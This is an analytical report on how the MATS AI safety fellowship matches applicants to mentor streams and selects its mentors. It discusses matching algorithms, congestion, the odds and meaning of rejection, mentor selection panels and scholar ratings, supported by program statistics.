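This is fairly close to deferred acceptance with the mentors going first. One difference is that applicants may have had to commit before they knew whether a better offer was coming. MATS also said it would consider whether one mentor was much keener on an applicant than another. Deferred acceptance ignores this because it uses only the order of each list.

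MATS now sends each successful applicant a single offer. It says the offer comes from "a final matching process" that uses both sides' rankings. In its instructions to applicants, MATS doesn't name the algorithm or say whether staff can change the result. The description fits deferred acceptance, but it also fits many other methods, including the one that gave Ben a reason to put Y first. MATS also doesn't tell applicants whether their stream rankings are visible to mentors. Ranking streams honestly is probably still the best policy, but applicants could be more sure of this if MATS published the algorithm.

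MATS also limits the size of the whole cohort. Deferred acceptance can handle a limit for each stream, but an overall limit requires another rule to decide which streams get fewer scholars than they asked for.

Mordig and colleagues describe how ELLIS, a European program that places doctoral students with AI researchers, used a form of deferred acceptance three times in its 2020 round, with the students always applying first. The first match gave each application to three evaluators, the second arranged interviews, and the third paired students with advisors.

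Before the interviews, advisors scored each student from 1 to 6. Scores of 1 to 4 showed how much the advisor wanted to interview the student. A 5 meant that the student didn't suit this advisor but might suit another, and a 6 meant that the student was unfit. After the interviews, both sides could change their rankings. At MATS, applicants rank streams when they apply to them, before any interviews, and MATS's instructions don't mention a chance to revise the order. If Ines finds in her interview that she and Holm don't get along, she may want to move him down her list.

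ELLIS staff could correct the matching results by hand, and the program had no algorithm to find each student's second advisor or to place people left unmatched. If MATS uses an algorithm, its staff may make similar adjustments.

The choice of algorithm may not matter much at MATS. An applicant's own ranking can affect which stream they join only if at least two streams want them. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* counts 257 places on mentors' lists in Summer 2026, excluding Neel Nanda's. Streams ranked 189 people, so each person was on about 1.4 lists on average, and probably more than half were on only one. For them, the only open question was whether that stream would make an offer.

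### How many people got their first choice?

MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* compares the stream that each of the 108 new scholars joined in Summer 2026 with their own list of preferences.

| Position on the scholar's list | Scholars | Share of all 108 | Share of the 90 with a listed stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% | 44% |
| Second | 21 | 19% | 23% |
| Third | 5 | 5% | 6% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% | 27% |
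| Not on the list | 18 | 17% | |

Sixty-six of the 108 people (61%) joined one of their top three streams. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* gives the figure as 73% because it counts only the 90 people whose stream was on their list. MATS writes in its commentary that the other 18 had often not submitted a list, while its technical notes suggest that none of them had. If the notes are right, 73% is the fairer figure, because people who ranked no streams can't have missed their top three. Some of the 18 may have applied to only one stream or come through Nanda's separate process.

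These results are much better than chance. If someone lists nine streams and each is equally likely to make the offer, they have a one in three chance of joining one of their top three. But the matching process probably isn't the main reason, since it made little difference for anyone on only one mentor's list. Ines would rank Holm highly because he works on interpretability, and he is more likely to want her for the same reason. She would probably also put more effort into answering his questions than anyone else's.

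It is harder to say whether applicants got the mentors they most wanted. Their time is limited, so they may skip a famous mentor with 400 applicants and write to someone who seems more likely to take them. They may also rank that person first, particularly if they don't know how MATS uses the rankings. If everybody did this, the share of applicants getting their "first choice" would rise without anyone being happier with their mentor.

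The figures also leave out everyone who didn't join. MATS made 126 offers, so 18 people turned one down or dropped out, some possibly because they didn't like the stream. MATS also doesn't report how far down their own lists mentors had to go.

Even if everyone ranked their choices honestly, a match that gave more people their first choice wouldn't always be better. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chi, the unstable swap gave two people their first choice, while deferred acceptance gave nobody theirs.

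### Automated advice about streams

A program could also improve matches earlier, by helping people work out which streams suit them. ELLIS used a simple method in its first match. Students and professors each named up to five research fields, and each pair's score was the number of fields they shared. Students could also name up to ten professors, whom the algorithm placed ahead of everyone else on the student's list.

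In Summer 2026, MATS used a language model to give mentors advisory labels on applicants. MATS found that 251 of the 257 places (97.7%) on mentors' ranked lists went to people the model had recommended advancing for that stream. But only 3.0% of the model's recommendations to advance an applicant ended with a mentor ranking that applicant. MATS concluded that the model worked well as a first filter, because it rarely missed a good match, but couldn't replace the mentors' own review.

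The first figure is high largely because the model advanced 91% of all applications. Had it assigned the same labels at random, it would still have advanced about 91% of the applications that mentors ranked. Mentors ranked 2.8% of all applications, 3.0% of those the model advanced, and 6% of those it labeled "strong advance".

The 3% figure is low partly because mentors have so few places. The model advanced 385 of Sharkey's 396 applicants, and he ranked five. It advanced 49 of the theorist Abram Demski's 60, and he ranked 13. The model's success rate was therefore 1% for Sharkey and 27% for Demski. But Demski ranked 22% of all his applicants, so almost any set of recommendations would have done well, and the higher rate doesn't show that the model matched Demski's taste much better than Sharkey's.

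More than half of the model's rejections came from four of the 46 streams. One was Peter Henderson's, where it rejected 242 of 295 applicants, including two of the five he ranked. Jeff Alstott ranked three of the 11 people the model had rejected for his stream, a higher rate than among those it had advanced. The numbers of ranked applicants are very small, but they are a reason to be careful about letting the model reject people for particular streams.

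This comparison covers only streams that people chose to apply to. But 71% of the model's labels were for other streams, and these might be the most useful to applicants. For example, Ines might not know that a stream on the mathematics of deep learning exists, and a recommendation could lead her to it. MATS's data can't show whether such recommendations would be good, because mentors never considered people who didn't apply to their streams.

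MATS found that some applicants were ranked by streams they hadn't named in their general application. It took this as a reason to make the early question about streams optional, since applicants and mentors could still find each other later.

### Too many applications

A fair matching process depends on mentors reading the applications properly. Economists use the word *congestion* for a market in which people have more options to evaluate than they have time for. MATS does not limit how many streams someone can apply to, and each additional application takes the mentor's time as well as the applicant's.

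*Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets* (Magnac and He, 2020) tested two ways of reducing congestion. In May 2013, 129 applicants to seven master's programs at the Toulouse School of Economics submitted a ranked list of programs under each of three sets of rules. The first let them apply to all seven programs freely, the second limited them to four, and the third required a motivation letter for every program after the first three. The school told them it would use one of the three for the real admissions, so they had a reason to take each seriously.

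Without either change, programs received an average of 75 applications each. They received 13 fewer with the limit and 16 fewer with the letters. Neither change significantly harmed the matches, as measured partly by the number of blocking pairs and the number of people left without a place.

Magnac and He then used these choices to estimate the effects of other rules. They estimated that adding a small burden to every application could halve the programs' screening work without making the matches worse. Limiting applicants to five or six programs didn't make the matches worse either, but it saved less work. Large burdens and very strict limits left more blocking pairs and more applicants without a place.

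*A Pigouvian Approach to Congestion in Matching Markets* (He and Magnac, 2018), an earlier version of the study, compares the burden of applying to a tax on pollution. Applicants don't have to do the reading they create for others, so a small burden makes them consider whether an application is worthwhile. The burden can help even if it only wastes the applicant's time.

MATS mentors already impose a burden like this when they set application questions. The applicant who joined the OpenAI stream in Autumn 2026 regretted writing about 1,000 words for a Meta stream they weren't very excited about. They applied to nine streams and now recommend applying to three to five. The effort is still useful, because mentors can judge applicants by their answers.

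It is less clear that MATS could safely add a limit. In Toulouse, 85% of applicants got their favorite program under all three sets of rules, so most never needed a fifth choice. MATS applicants face far more competition, and most are turned down by every stream they apply to.

MATS considered a limit of about ten streams per applicant and found no strong case for it, partly because it thought the extra applications made little work for mentors. Its figures suggest that a limit could save mentors considerable work. A limit of ten would have affected about 300 people and cut stream applications by about a quarter. The 82 people who applied to more than 20 streams averaged 26.5 each and sent nearly a quarter of all stream applications. But people who applied widely also tended to have higher composite scores, so mentors would lose applications from some of the people they would most want to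 consider.

Interviews can become congested too, and a match at the end can't fix this. The applicant in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* received twelve interview invitations and five acceptances, but chose another opportunity over MATS. MATS now makes each applicant at most one offer, but judging by its instructions, twelve mentors could still interview the same person.

ELLIS tried to spread interviews out by assigning three to each promising student, without giving any advisor more than they had agreed to. Advisors had to hold the first 80% of the interviews the algorithm assigned them, and the rest were voluntary. There still weren't enough interviews for everyone, and Mordig and colleagues report that some students had only one or two. If MATS did something similar, the strongest applicants would meet fewer mentors, and mentors would have to interview some applicants who weren't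 at the top of their lists. Busy mentors might not agree to that, but a few more applicants would get the chance to change a mentor's mind.

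## Why can one applicant get opposite answers from different streams?

In Summer 2026, streams ranked applicants trained by Neel Nanda at about the same rate whether they had passed or failed MATS's central stage. MATS found 23 of these trainees in its ordinary application process. Fourteen failed the central stage, and eight of them (57%) still ended up on a stream's ranked list. The other nine passed, and streams ranked five of them (56%).

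These eight cases don't prove that the central stage made eight mistakes. An applicant needs to be on only one list to count as ranked, and MATS says that most of these rankings came through Nanda's separate process. He had already picked his trainees based on a long research task, and had then seen them do more research. If he ranked them again, he was confirming his own earlier judgment rather than giving a second opinion. Some may have been on Arthur Conmy's list instead, but Conmy works for Nanda, so his ranking wouldn't be fully independent either.

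A ranking from a mentor who had no connection to Nanda and had seen only the ordinary application would be better evidence, but MATS doesn't report which streams ranked the eight. The groups are also so small that the true rates could be more than 20 percentage points higher or lower. Still, the case shows that two processes with different evidence led to opposite conclusions about the same people. The central stage graded written materials, while Nanda had seen the trainees' research.

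The Megastream, the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream, rejected 80 people after a five-hour engineering test. According to MATS, 29% of them (about 23 people) were still ranked, so other streams must have ranked them. Only 19% of all the empirical applicants who reached mentors were ranked, so the people who failed this test did better than average elsewhere. They were probably strong applicants, since the Megastream had shortlisted them for the test.

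### Rejection without disagreement

Two mentors can agree completely about how good an applicant is and still give opposite answers, because they rank different shares of their applicants. Lee Sharkey ranked five of his 396 applicants, or 1.3%. Team Shard, which works on interpretability and oversight, ranked 12 of 217, or 5.5%. If the two groups of applicants were equally strong, someone 3% from the top of each would make Team Shard's list and miss Sharkey's. A famous mentor may also attract stronger applicants, which would make the difference in difficulty larger.

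The odds of being ranked varied widely between streams, according to a table from MATS. David Lindner of Google DeepMind ranked two of 306 applicants, while Jeff Alstott ranked 25 of 163. Five of the 46 streams ranked nobody, although they received 1,041 applications between them, about one in nine of the total. One of the five had dropped out. MATS doesn't explain the other four, but their applicants can't have learned much about their own abilities from being rejected.

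Small differences of opinion also matter more when each mentor has few places. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that the gap between those accepted and rejected can be small. Two mentors with five places each could agree on which 30 applicants are good and still choose ten different people.

### Different tasks and different projects

Mentors who use different tests often prefer different people. In Summer 2026, the research-taste test and the composite score were about equally good at predicting who would be ranked, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62 among the 393 people who took the test. But MATS found almost no correlation between the two scores (0.03). Among these applicants, a stream that relied on the test and one that relied on the composite would have chosen largely different people, with about equal justification.

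In Autumn 2026, eight of nine streams rejected the applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. The ninth, at OpenAI, held a 25-minute interview, which began with the applicant presenting a paper the stream had sent the day before. The applicant prepared thoroughly and thought the presentation went very well. They had just done poorly on a coding test, so a stream that used a timed coding exercise might have rejected them.

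The project can matter just as much. Holm might want Ines for her mathematics, while a mentor who needs a working monitor within a month might reject her because she codes slowly, and both decisions could be right.

### What agreement between mentors means for an applicant

Suppose that Ines applies to ten streams and has a 3% chance at each, which is close to the average of 2.8% in Summer 2026. If the mentors judge her independently, her chance of at least one acceptance is

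1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰ = 26%.

If they all judge identically, the first mentor's answer settles the other nine, and her chance is still 3%.

Real mentors presumably fall somewhere in between. For example, a quarter of applicants might have a 12% chance at every stream and the rest no chance anywhere, which still averages 3%. If everyone applied to ten streams, each applicant in the stronger quarter would have a 72% chance of at least one acceptance, so about 18% of all applicants would get one.

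In all three cases, people who apply to ten streams get an average of 0.3 acceptances. Agreement between mentors changes how those acceptances are distributed. If mentors choose independently, about a quarter of applicants get in somewhere, usually to one stream. If they all make the same choices, 3% of applicants get into all ten streams and the rest get into none.

The Summer 2026 results look more like the independent case. Ranked applicants were on only about 1.4 lists each, and 18% of those who applied to streams were on at least one. If each application had independently had a 2.8% chance of putting the applicant on a list, about 20% would have been on at least one, given how many streams people applied to. This comparison is rough, partly because the 18% includes people whom only Nanda ranked, while the 2.8% excludes his stream.

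A policy mentor and an interpretability mentor can both choose carefully and never pick the same person, so opposite answers don't mean that mentors chose at random.

### Does applying to more streams help?

People who applied to more streams were generally more likely to be ranked. The table shows figures from MATS alongside how many people would have been ranked if each application had an independent 2.8% chance.

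| Streams applied to | People | Average composite | Ranked | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 1.29 | 5.5% | 4% |
| 3–5 | 246 | 1.37 | 18.7% | 11% |
| 6–10 | 292 | 2.07 | 17.5% | 20% |
| 11–15 | 142 | 2.32 | 26.8% | 30% |
| 16–20 | 78 | 2.67 | 29.5% | 40% |
| More than 20 | 82 | 2.51 | 23.2% | 53% |

The biggest improvement is between the first two rows. MATS describes people who applied to one or two streams as mostly weaker candidates, but they had almost the same average composite as people who applied to three to five. But the composite was designed for empirical applicants and may be a poor measure of the theory and policy applicants in these groups. Some theory streams also ranked an unusually large share of their applicants.

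People who applied to more than 20 streams did much worse than expected if each stream's decision were independent, even though their composite scores were above average. Mentors may have agreed about them to some extent, so an applicant rejected by one mentor was more likely to be rejected by another. The applicants may also have written weaker answers because they had so many to write, or applied to streams that didn't suit them. The figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

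Stronger applicants tend to apply to more streams, with a correlation of +0.43 between the composite and the number of streams. To separate the two, MATS put both into one model, which gave standardized coefficients of +0.28 for the number of streams and +0.19 for the composite. MATS concluded that the composite "carries most of the weight" and that the remaining effect of applying widely is small, but the coefficients are in the opposite order. MATS gives no margins of error, but a rough estimate puts each standard error at about 0.09, so the difference could easily be chance, and neither factor clearly matters more.

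MATS has a better case for calling the effect of applying to more streams small. The coefficient of +0.28 means that, among applicants with the same composite, those who applied to about seven more streams had roughly 32% higher odds of being ranked. If the chances at each stream were independent, going from eight streams to 15 would about double the odds.

SPAR's results look similar, and it has no central score to complicate them. In Fall 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If applications had been independent and everyone had done as well per application as the first group, the other two figures would have been about 31% and 52%.

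None of this shows how much another application would have helped any particular person. The composite misses a lot, and someone with a good publication record or wide interests might both apply to more streams and impress more mentors. But people who are unsure where they fit may apply everywhere, which would hide some of the benefit. Another application is unlikely to hurt directly, because mentors make their own decisions, but it can take time away from better applications.

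### The time it takes

Three applicants to MATS recorded how long they spent.

| Round | Hours | How they spent the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 31 | Written answers and an unusually large number of interviews | Five acceptances |
| Winter 2026 | 22 | 4 on the general application, 13 on streams, 2 on a coding test, 3 on a work test | No offer |
| Autumn 2026 | 35–40 | 2 on the general application, 4 on tests, 20–25 on streams, 10 on interview preparation | One offer |

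The first applicant, who wrote *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, had nine interviews in one week. The third applicant spent about two and a half hours per stream, and thought that similar people could complete the process in about 24 hours by applying to fewer streams and preparing more sensibly. For an applicant with average chances, spending two and a half hours on a stream adds less than three percentage points to the chance of getting in.

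These totals may not include the time spent choosing streams. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* (2026), by a former scholar on Team Shard, points out that spending 20 minutes on each of ten mentors takes more than three hours. At that rate, covering all 46 streams in the Summer 2026 table would take about 15 hours. In Autumn 2026, applicants had only about a week to take the central tests and write all their stream answers.

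The former Team Shard scholar also complains that several fellowships set their deadlines for the same weekend. Applicants with full-time jobs may have to choose between them or write worse answers for all. If mentors read those answers as signs of ability, they will partly be selecting people with free time. Fellowships could help by publishing the list of mentors early and leaving two weekends between an invitation and its deadline.

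MATS told applicants in 2026 that applying to more streams doesn't improve results much. For most people, the figures support applying to a few streams rather than one or two, but provide much weaker support for applying to 15. Streams with several mentors are a sensible choice because one set of answers reaches all the mentors.

### What a rejection means

One rejection is only weak evidence about an applicant's ability, because nearly every application to a stream fails. In the earlier example, a quarter of applicants had a 12% chance at each stream and the others had none. If Ines doesn't know which group she is in, a rejection from Holm lowers the probability that she is in the stronger group from 25% to about 23%. Ten rejections lower it to about 8.5%, and her chance at the next stream falls from 3% to 1%. A long run of rejections is therefore a good reason to change something, such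 as the kind of stream she applies to or the research she can show.

The timing of the rejection also matters. If the central stage rejected Ines, no mentor had judged her. She learns more from a rejection after a work test or interview, since the mentor was interested enough to look closely. But she may still not know whether her work fell short or another applicant's was slightly better.

Rejection letters often don't help applicants understand why they were turned down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares letters from more than 20 organizations. It divides rejected applicants into four groups: near misses, people who need more training, people who are unlikely ever to fit, and people who applied to the wrong stream. Many organizations send all four groups the same letter, usually with advice to reapply. MATS does better than most, with different letters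 for different stages. One person who reached the final stage in Summer 2026 received detailed comments on their work test, though language models wrote much of the feedback.

Reapplying works for some people. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants in Summer 2026 and 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages and says mentors didn't see the two groups very differently. But among empirical applicants who reached mentors, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. The two groups had nearly identical average composites (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors seem to have seen something in returning applicants that the composite missed.

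The figures show that a rejection needn't be final. They don't show that the earlier rejections were wrong, because those who reapply may be the ones who came close the first time or who have since done better research. MATS says that past applications don't count against anyone and that it often accepts people who have applied many times.

A rejected applicant can sometimes use the work, too. *Honest take on AI safety programs* describes a SPAR mentor whose work task suggested applying one of his techniques to models' written reasoning. He rejected the applicant, who pursued the idea anyway and turned it into a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. This is one case, and workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, but the applicant could evidently do publishable work on the mentor's topic.

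### Shared tasks, reusable answers and referrals

Programs could reduce the work of applying to many mentors by having them share a task, but this would make the mentors' decisions more alike. If ten mentors all rely on one test, a bad afternoon can lose an applicant all ten places, and their chances move from the 26% case towards the 3% one. About 23 people whom the Megastream rejected after its test found a place on another list, which would have been harder if every stream had used the same test. Mentors could keep their decisions more independent by sharing the task but grading the answers separately, though that would take them longer.

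Reusing material is less risky. Applicants from earlier 2026 rounds can pre-fill their MATS application, and Astra let applicants to its January 2026 cohort reuse their coding score and references from MATS. Answers about a particular mentor's research are harder to reuse and take most of the time.

Mentors can also refer people to each other. Nanda didn't take about 24 people from his Summer 2025 trial phase, but five of them, roughly a fifth, found other MATS mentors through it. That is far better than the usual odds, but Nanda had already selected them for the trial, and they had a finished research project to show. Mentors sometimes also find people without a referral. The Winter 2026 applicant in the table above got their only work test from a mentor they hadn't applied to.

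Referrals between programs would be harder. The former Team Shard scholar suggests that fellowships write recommendation letters for promising people they reject, stating their strengths and weaknesses and why they didn't get a place. Another program could then fast-track them. The 63 people on MATS's Summer 2026 waitlist would be obvious candidates for these letters, because at least one mentor wanted each of them.

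The comparison of rejection letters proposes something similar, along with a shared database of applicants, but raises doubts about both. Programs might not trust each other's judgments, and their staff might not have time to write or read the letters. Applicants also tailor what they write to each program, which makes it harder to tell where else they would fit. Someone is already building a database of this kind, though data protection law may limit what programs can share. If the database recorded rejections as well as recommendations, it could also make programs' decisions less independent, and one program's mistake could affect an applicant's chances at others.

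## Who chooses the mentors, and how does that shape the research that gets scholars?

When mentors choose scholars by their own standards, the people who choose the mentors indirectly choose those standards too. They also decide what scholars can work on, because an applicant interested in a question that no mentor studies has nobody to apply to.

Many more researchers want to mentor at MATS than it can support. According to MATS, 87 people applied to mentor in Winter 2024–25 and expected to take 223 scholars between them, for a cohort of about 80. For Summer 2025, 115 people applied. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, which draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, reports that AI safety organizations have too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. MATS may still attract many applicants because supervising a scholar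 for an hour or so a week, while MATS pays the stipend, is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. Some of the applicants may also not be very senior.

### How MATS picked its mentors

For the Winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS's executives chose the mentors themselves. Just over half of the scholars' presentations that winter were about interpretability. MATS wanted a more varied mix and decided to set up an advisory board.

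By Winter 2024–25, the program had a more formal method for choosing mentors. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and used the 12 who were available. The advisors came from AI safety nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and they mostly rated prospective mentors whose research they knew something about. For each one, they could give a score from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of scholars, and their confidence in the rating. They also declared conflicts of interest. The median prospective mentor had four reviewers, and all but one had at least three.

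Staff then averaged the scores, taking confidence and conflicts into account. As a rule of thumb, they accepted everyone with a 7 or higher and some people between 5 and 7 who would make the research more diverse. MATS did this partly because it suspected its panel had biases. In neglected areas, staff paid special attention to what the specialists thought.

The number of places for each mentor depended on the advisors' scores and suggestions. For returning mentors, staff also looked at ratings from past scholars and from MATS's research managers, who support scholars during the program.

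MATS set these cut-offs partly to fill 80 places, so someone with a lower score might have got in if the cohort had been larger. Staff also made exceptions, such as accepting a very prominent researcher who had expressed interest late. When some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS had offered them, staff gave the unused places to other mentors or to people on a waiting list. MATS ended up with 77 scholars.

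An average can hide disagreement among reviewers. A prospective mentor with four 7s gets in automatically, while someone with two 10s and two 3s averages 6.5 and depends on the staff's discretion, even though half the reviewers think they are outstanding. Averages of so few scores are also imprecise. If one reviewer's score typically differs by 2 points from what a very large panel would give, the average of four scores will typically be off by 2/√4 = 1 point, enough to turn a 7.5 into a 6.5. Letting staff decide on candidates in the middle of the scale is a reasonable response to both problems, but it gives staff more influence than the phrase "advisors select mentors" suggests.

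### Which subjects gained and lost

The table shows the results for each research track. "Agency" includes theoretical models of ideal agents and work on how AI systems might cooperate. MATS's figures by track add up to 86 prospective mentors, one short of the total.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
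| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

Interpretability had the most prospective mentors and the lowest acceptance rate, even though half of the advisors on the panel worked on it. Those advisors may have judged their own field harshly, or its popularity may have attracted more inexperienced volunteers. Staff had wanted less interpretability since the previous winter, so they may also have held the numbers down on purpose. MATS doesn't say which of these mattered most.

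The interpretability mentors who were accepted received more scholars each than mentors in any other field, so interpretability had 18% of the mentors but 23% of the scholars. That 23% is still far below the field's 52% share of presentations a year earlier. The two measures aren't quite the same, but a drop that large suggests changing the mentors can change a program's research within a year.

Agency research had much less support on the panel, where only one advisor worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. Since nearly every prospective mentor had at least three reviewers, those in this area must have had mostly reviewers from other fields. They may be less attached to the field's habits, but they may also find it harder to tell good theoretical work from bad.

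### The chain of trust

MATS staff have a say at every step of its "chain of trust", which runs from advisors to mentors to scholars to projects. They pick the advisors and make the final decisions about mentors. Since Summer 2026, they have also controlled how many offers go out and, through the central stage, which applicants reach most mentors. During the program, scholars write a research plan, and MATS decides who can stay for the extension. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, about 80% of those who applied for an extension in recent cohorts got one.

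Some mistakes made early in the selection process can't be corrected later. If the advisors and staff undervalue a subject, it gets no stream, so there is no mentor to notice a promising applicant for it.

The mentors Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Marius Hobbhahn were also among the advisors. MATS ignored any scores they gave themselves and asked advisors to flag other conflicts of interest. An advisor could still favor people who think about AI safety the way they do without having a conflict to flag.

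At first, MATS kept all the advisors' names private. A commenter on its account of the method objected that totals such as "6 worked on control" gave outsiders very little to check, and asked MATS to be more specific or list the names. MATS replied that anonymity protects honest ratings, as in peer review, and that the integrity of such a process depends on its editors, who here were MATS's own staff and main funders. The commenter answered that anonymous review is fairly recent in journals and doesn't have a great record, and suggested at least letting advisors choose to be named. MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors. Outsiders can now judge the panel's range of views, but they still can't see how any advisor rated anyone.

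MATS planned to use almost the same method for Summer 2025. It kept the ten named advisors and added at least five more, including Ben Garfinkel, who directs GovAI, and Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who work on cooperation between AI systems. These additions strengthened the panel in two of the areas where it had been thin.

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 scholars and 100 mentors, up from 77 scholars and 38 mentors in Winter 2024–25. Some mentors belong to research groups that take part as a whole, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These groups presumably have a large say in which of their researchers become mentors. MATS still lets researchers apply individually, and has opened mentor applications for its 2027 cohorts.

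There are barely more scholars than mentors, so how much research a subject gets now depends on the final allocation of offers as well as on which mentors are approved. In Summer 2026, some streams ranked no applicants, and ranked theory applicants were less likely to get an offer than ranked empirical ones.

### Counting the bets

Other programs make similar choices when they approve mentors or projects. Garg studied the combined result of these choices in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), collecting projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelling each with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying for AI safety positions for months, mostly without success, came to see fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". On this view, the lists show what the field is training its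 next researchers to do.

A count like this measures what mentors offer, which can differ from what scholars end up doing. The result also depends on how one weights the programs. SPAR had more than 130 projects in Spring 2026, while MATS had 46 streams that summer. If every listing counts equally, the total mostly reflects SPAR, a part-time program. Weighting by scholars' hours would give MATS much more influence.

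In Summer 2026, MATS classed eight of its 46 streams (17%) as interpretability, 11 (24%) as dangerous-capability evaluations and 13 (28%) as control and oversight. In MATS's Winter 2024–25 figures, the closest equivalents had 18%, 21% and 29% of the mentors. The categories don't match exactly, but the balance between these areas seems to have hardly changed while the number of mentors more than doubled.

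The balance also looks similar to the field's. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* roughly estimates that more than 80% of full-time technical AI safety researchers do empirical work. In Winter 2024–25, 59 of MATS's 69 technical scholars (86%) were in the three mostly empirical tracks.

### Do mentors reproduce their own agendas?

We would expect a stable mix if mentor choice reproduces existing research agendas. To become a mentor, a researcher usually needs work that other experts already respect. The mentor then picks people who suit that work, and they spend between three months and more than a year on it. Some of them go on to supervise others, as Nanda's former scholar Arthur Conmy has. Someone with a new idea that no mentor shares may never get in, even if the idea is good.

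In early 2024, MATS had about 60 scholars in a field of perhaps 500 technical researchers, and it recognized that taking too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the whole field.

Pressures outside fellowships also affect what researchers work on. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wished that the typical AI safety researcher would choose more ambitious problems, and blamed incentives in jobs and funding. A scholar who wants a job afterwards has good reason to work on what employers already do, even if the mentor would allow less conventional work.

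Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and was one of MATS's advisors, replied to Braun that he was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's ambitious theoretical work, but thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, and he thought the people doing it could have done something more useful. If he is right, too many newcomers followed one ambitious agenda, and choosing mentors more strictly would have helped. Nanda and Sharkey, who sat on the same panel, would presumably disagree, since they have built their careers on interpretability.

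One defense of letting mentors choose their own scholars rests on that kind of disagreement. MATS has described its mentors as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some can succeed even if others fail. When there are many mentors with different views, no single mistaken agenda takes up the whole cohort.

How well this works depends on how independent the bets are. Suppose that *n* mentors' agendas are equally risky, and that the success of any two has a correlation of *r*. Together they spread the risk as well as

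*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

fully independent agendas would. If *r* is 0.2, 38 mentors are worth about 4.5 independent bets, and 100 mentors only about 4.8. The value of 0.2 is just an illustration, but it shows why adding mentors who share assumptions does little to reduce the risk. One mentor with a really different approach could add more than 20 similar ones.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team shows how mentors' research choices can be linked. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the whole team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now tries to solve problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and checks its progress with experiments. Nanda, Engels and Conmy all have MATS streams, so the team's change of direction affected several streams at once.

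The same example also counts against the claim that mentors simply reproduce old agendas, because these mentors dropped a central part of theirs within about a year. A count by research area wouldn't show this change, since the team still works on interpretability. Research at MATS may therefore have changed a lot within each area, even though the areas' shares stayed stable. But established researchers made this change, so it doesn't show that a newcomer with an unfamiliar idea could find a mentor.

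Scholars have some room to bring their own ideas. According to yeedrag, MATS applicants either come up with a project while applying or work one out with their mentor after getting in. MATS says scholars become more independent as the program goes on. How much freedom they have depends on the stream, since some mentors, like Hobbhahn, supervise only one project.

Even a generous mentor will only accept someone whose interests they find promising, so this freedom mostly helps people whose ideas are fairly close to a mentor's. GovAI's fellows, who settle on a topic after selection, have more room. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes them as doing a project "of their choice". Someone with an unusual idea doesn't need a particular mentor to approve of it first, but they still need GovAI's staff to select them and a supervisor who knows enough about the subject to help.

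## Do mentors choose better than a central process would?

The available evidence doesn't show whether mentors choose scholars better than a central process would. A fair test would measure every scholar's work in the same way, using a judge other than the mentor who picked the scholar. Most of MATS's evidence doesn't meet these conditions. Mentors rate their own scholars, and the tests of the composite score mostly measure whether it agrees with mentors' choices, which doesn't show that either is right.

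### Mentors' ratings over four cohorts

Mentors mark each scholar on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS averages the four marks into a rating out of 10.

| Cohort | Who selected | Scholars rated | Mean | Middle half of ratings | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Streams | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38–8.12 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Streams | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50–8.00 | 33% |
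| Summer 2025 | Streams | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56–7.75 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | Streams, with partial central review | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75–8.25 | 40% |

MATS may be slightly too cautious in seeing no clear jump in quality in Winter 2026. That cohort's mean rating is 0.30 above the average of the three earlier cohorts, and the spread of the ratings suggests a standard error of about 0.13, so the rise is probably not just chance. The shares in the last column are less reliable. The 22% for Summer 2024 looks too low, because a quarter of that cohort scored about 8.12 or above, according to the same table. In Winter 2024–25, at least six people scored exactly 8, so a slightly higher threshold would have cut that cohort's 33% to 25% or less.

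The rise may have causes other than better selection. MATS says it measured quality with different instruments in different cohorts, and some mentors presumably mark more generously than others. A change in the instrument or the mix of mentors could easily move the average by 0.3. Mentors also have a reason to think well of people they picked themselves, since a low mark reflects badly on their judgment.

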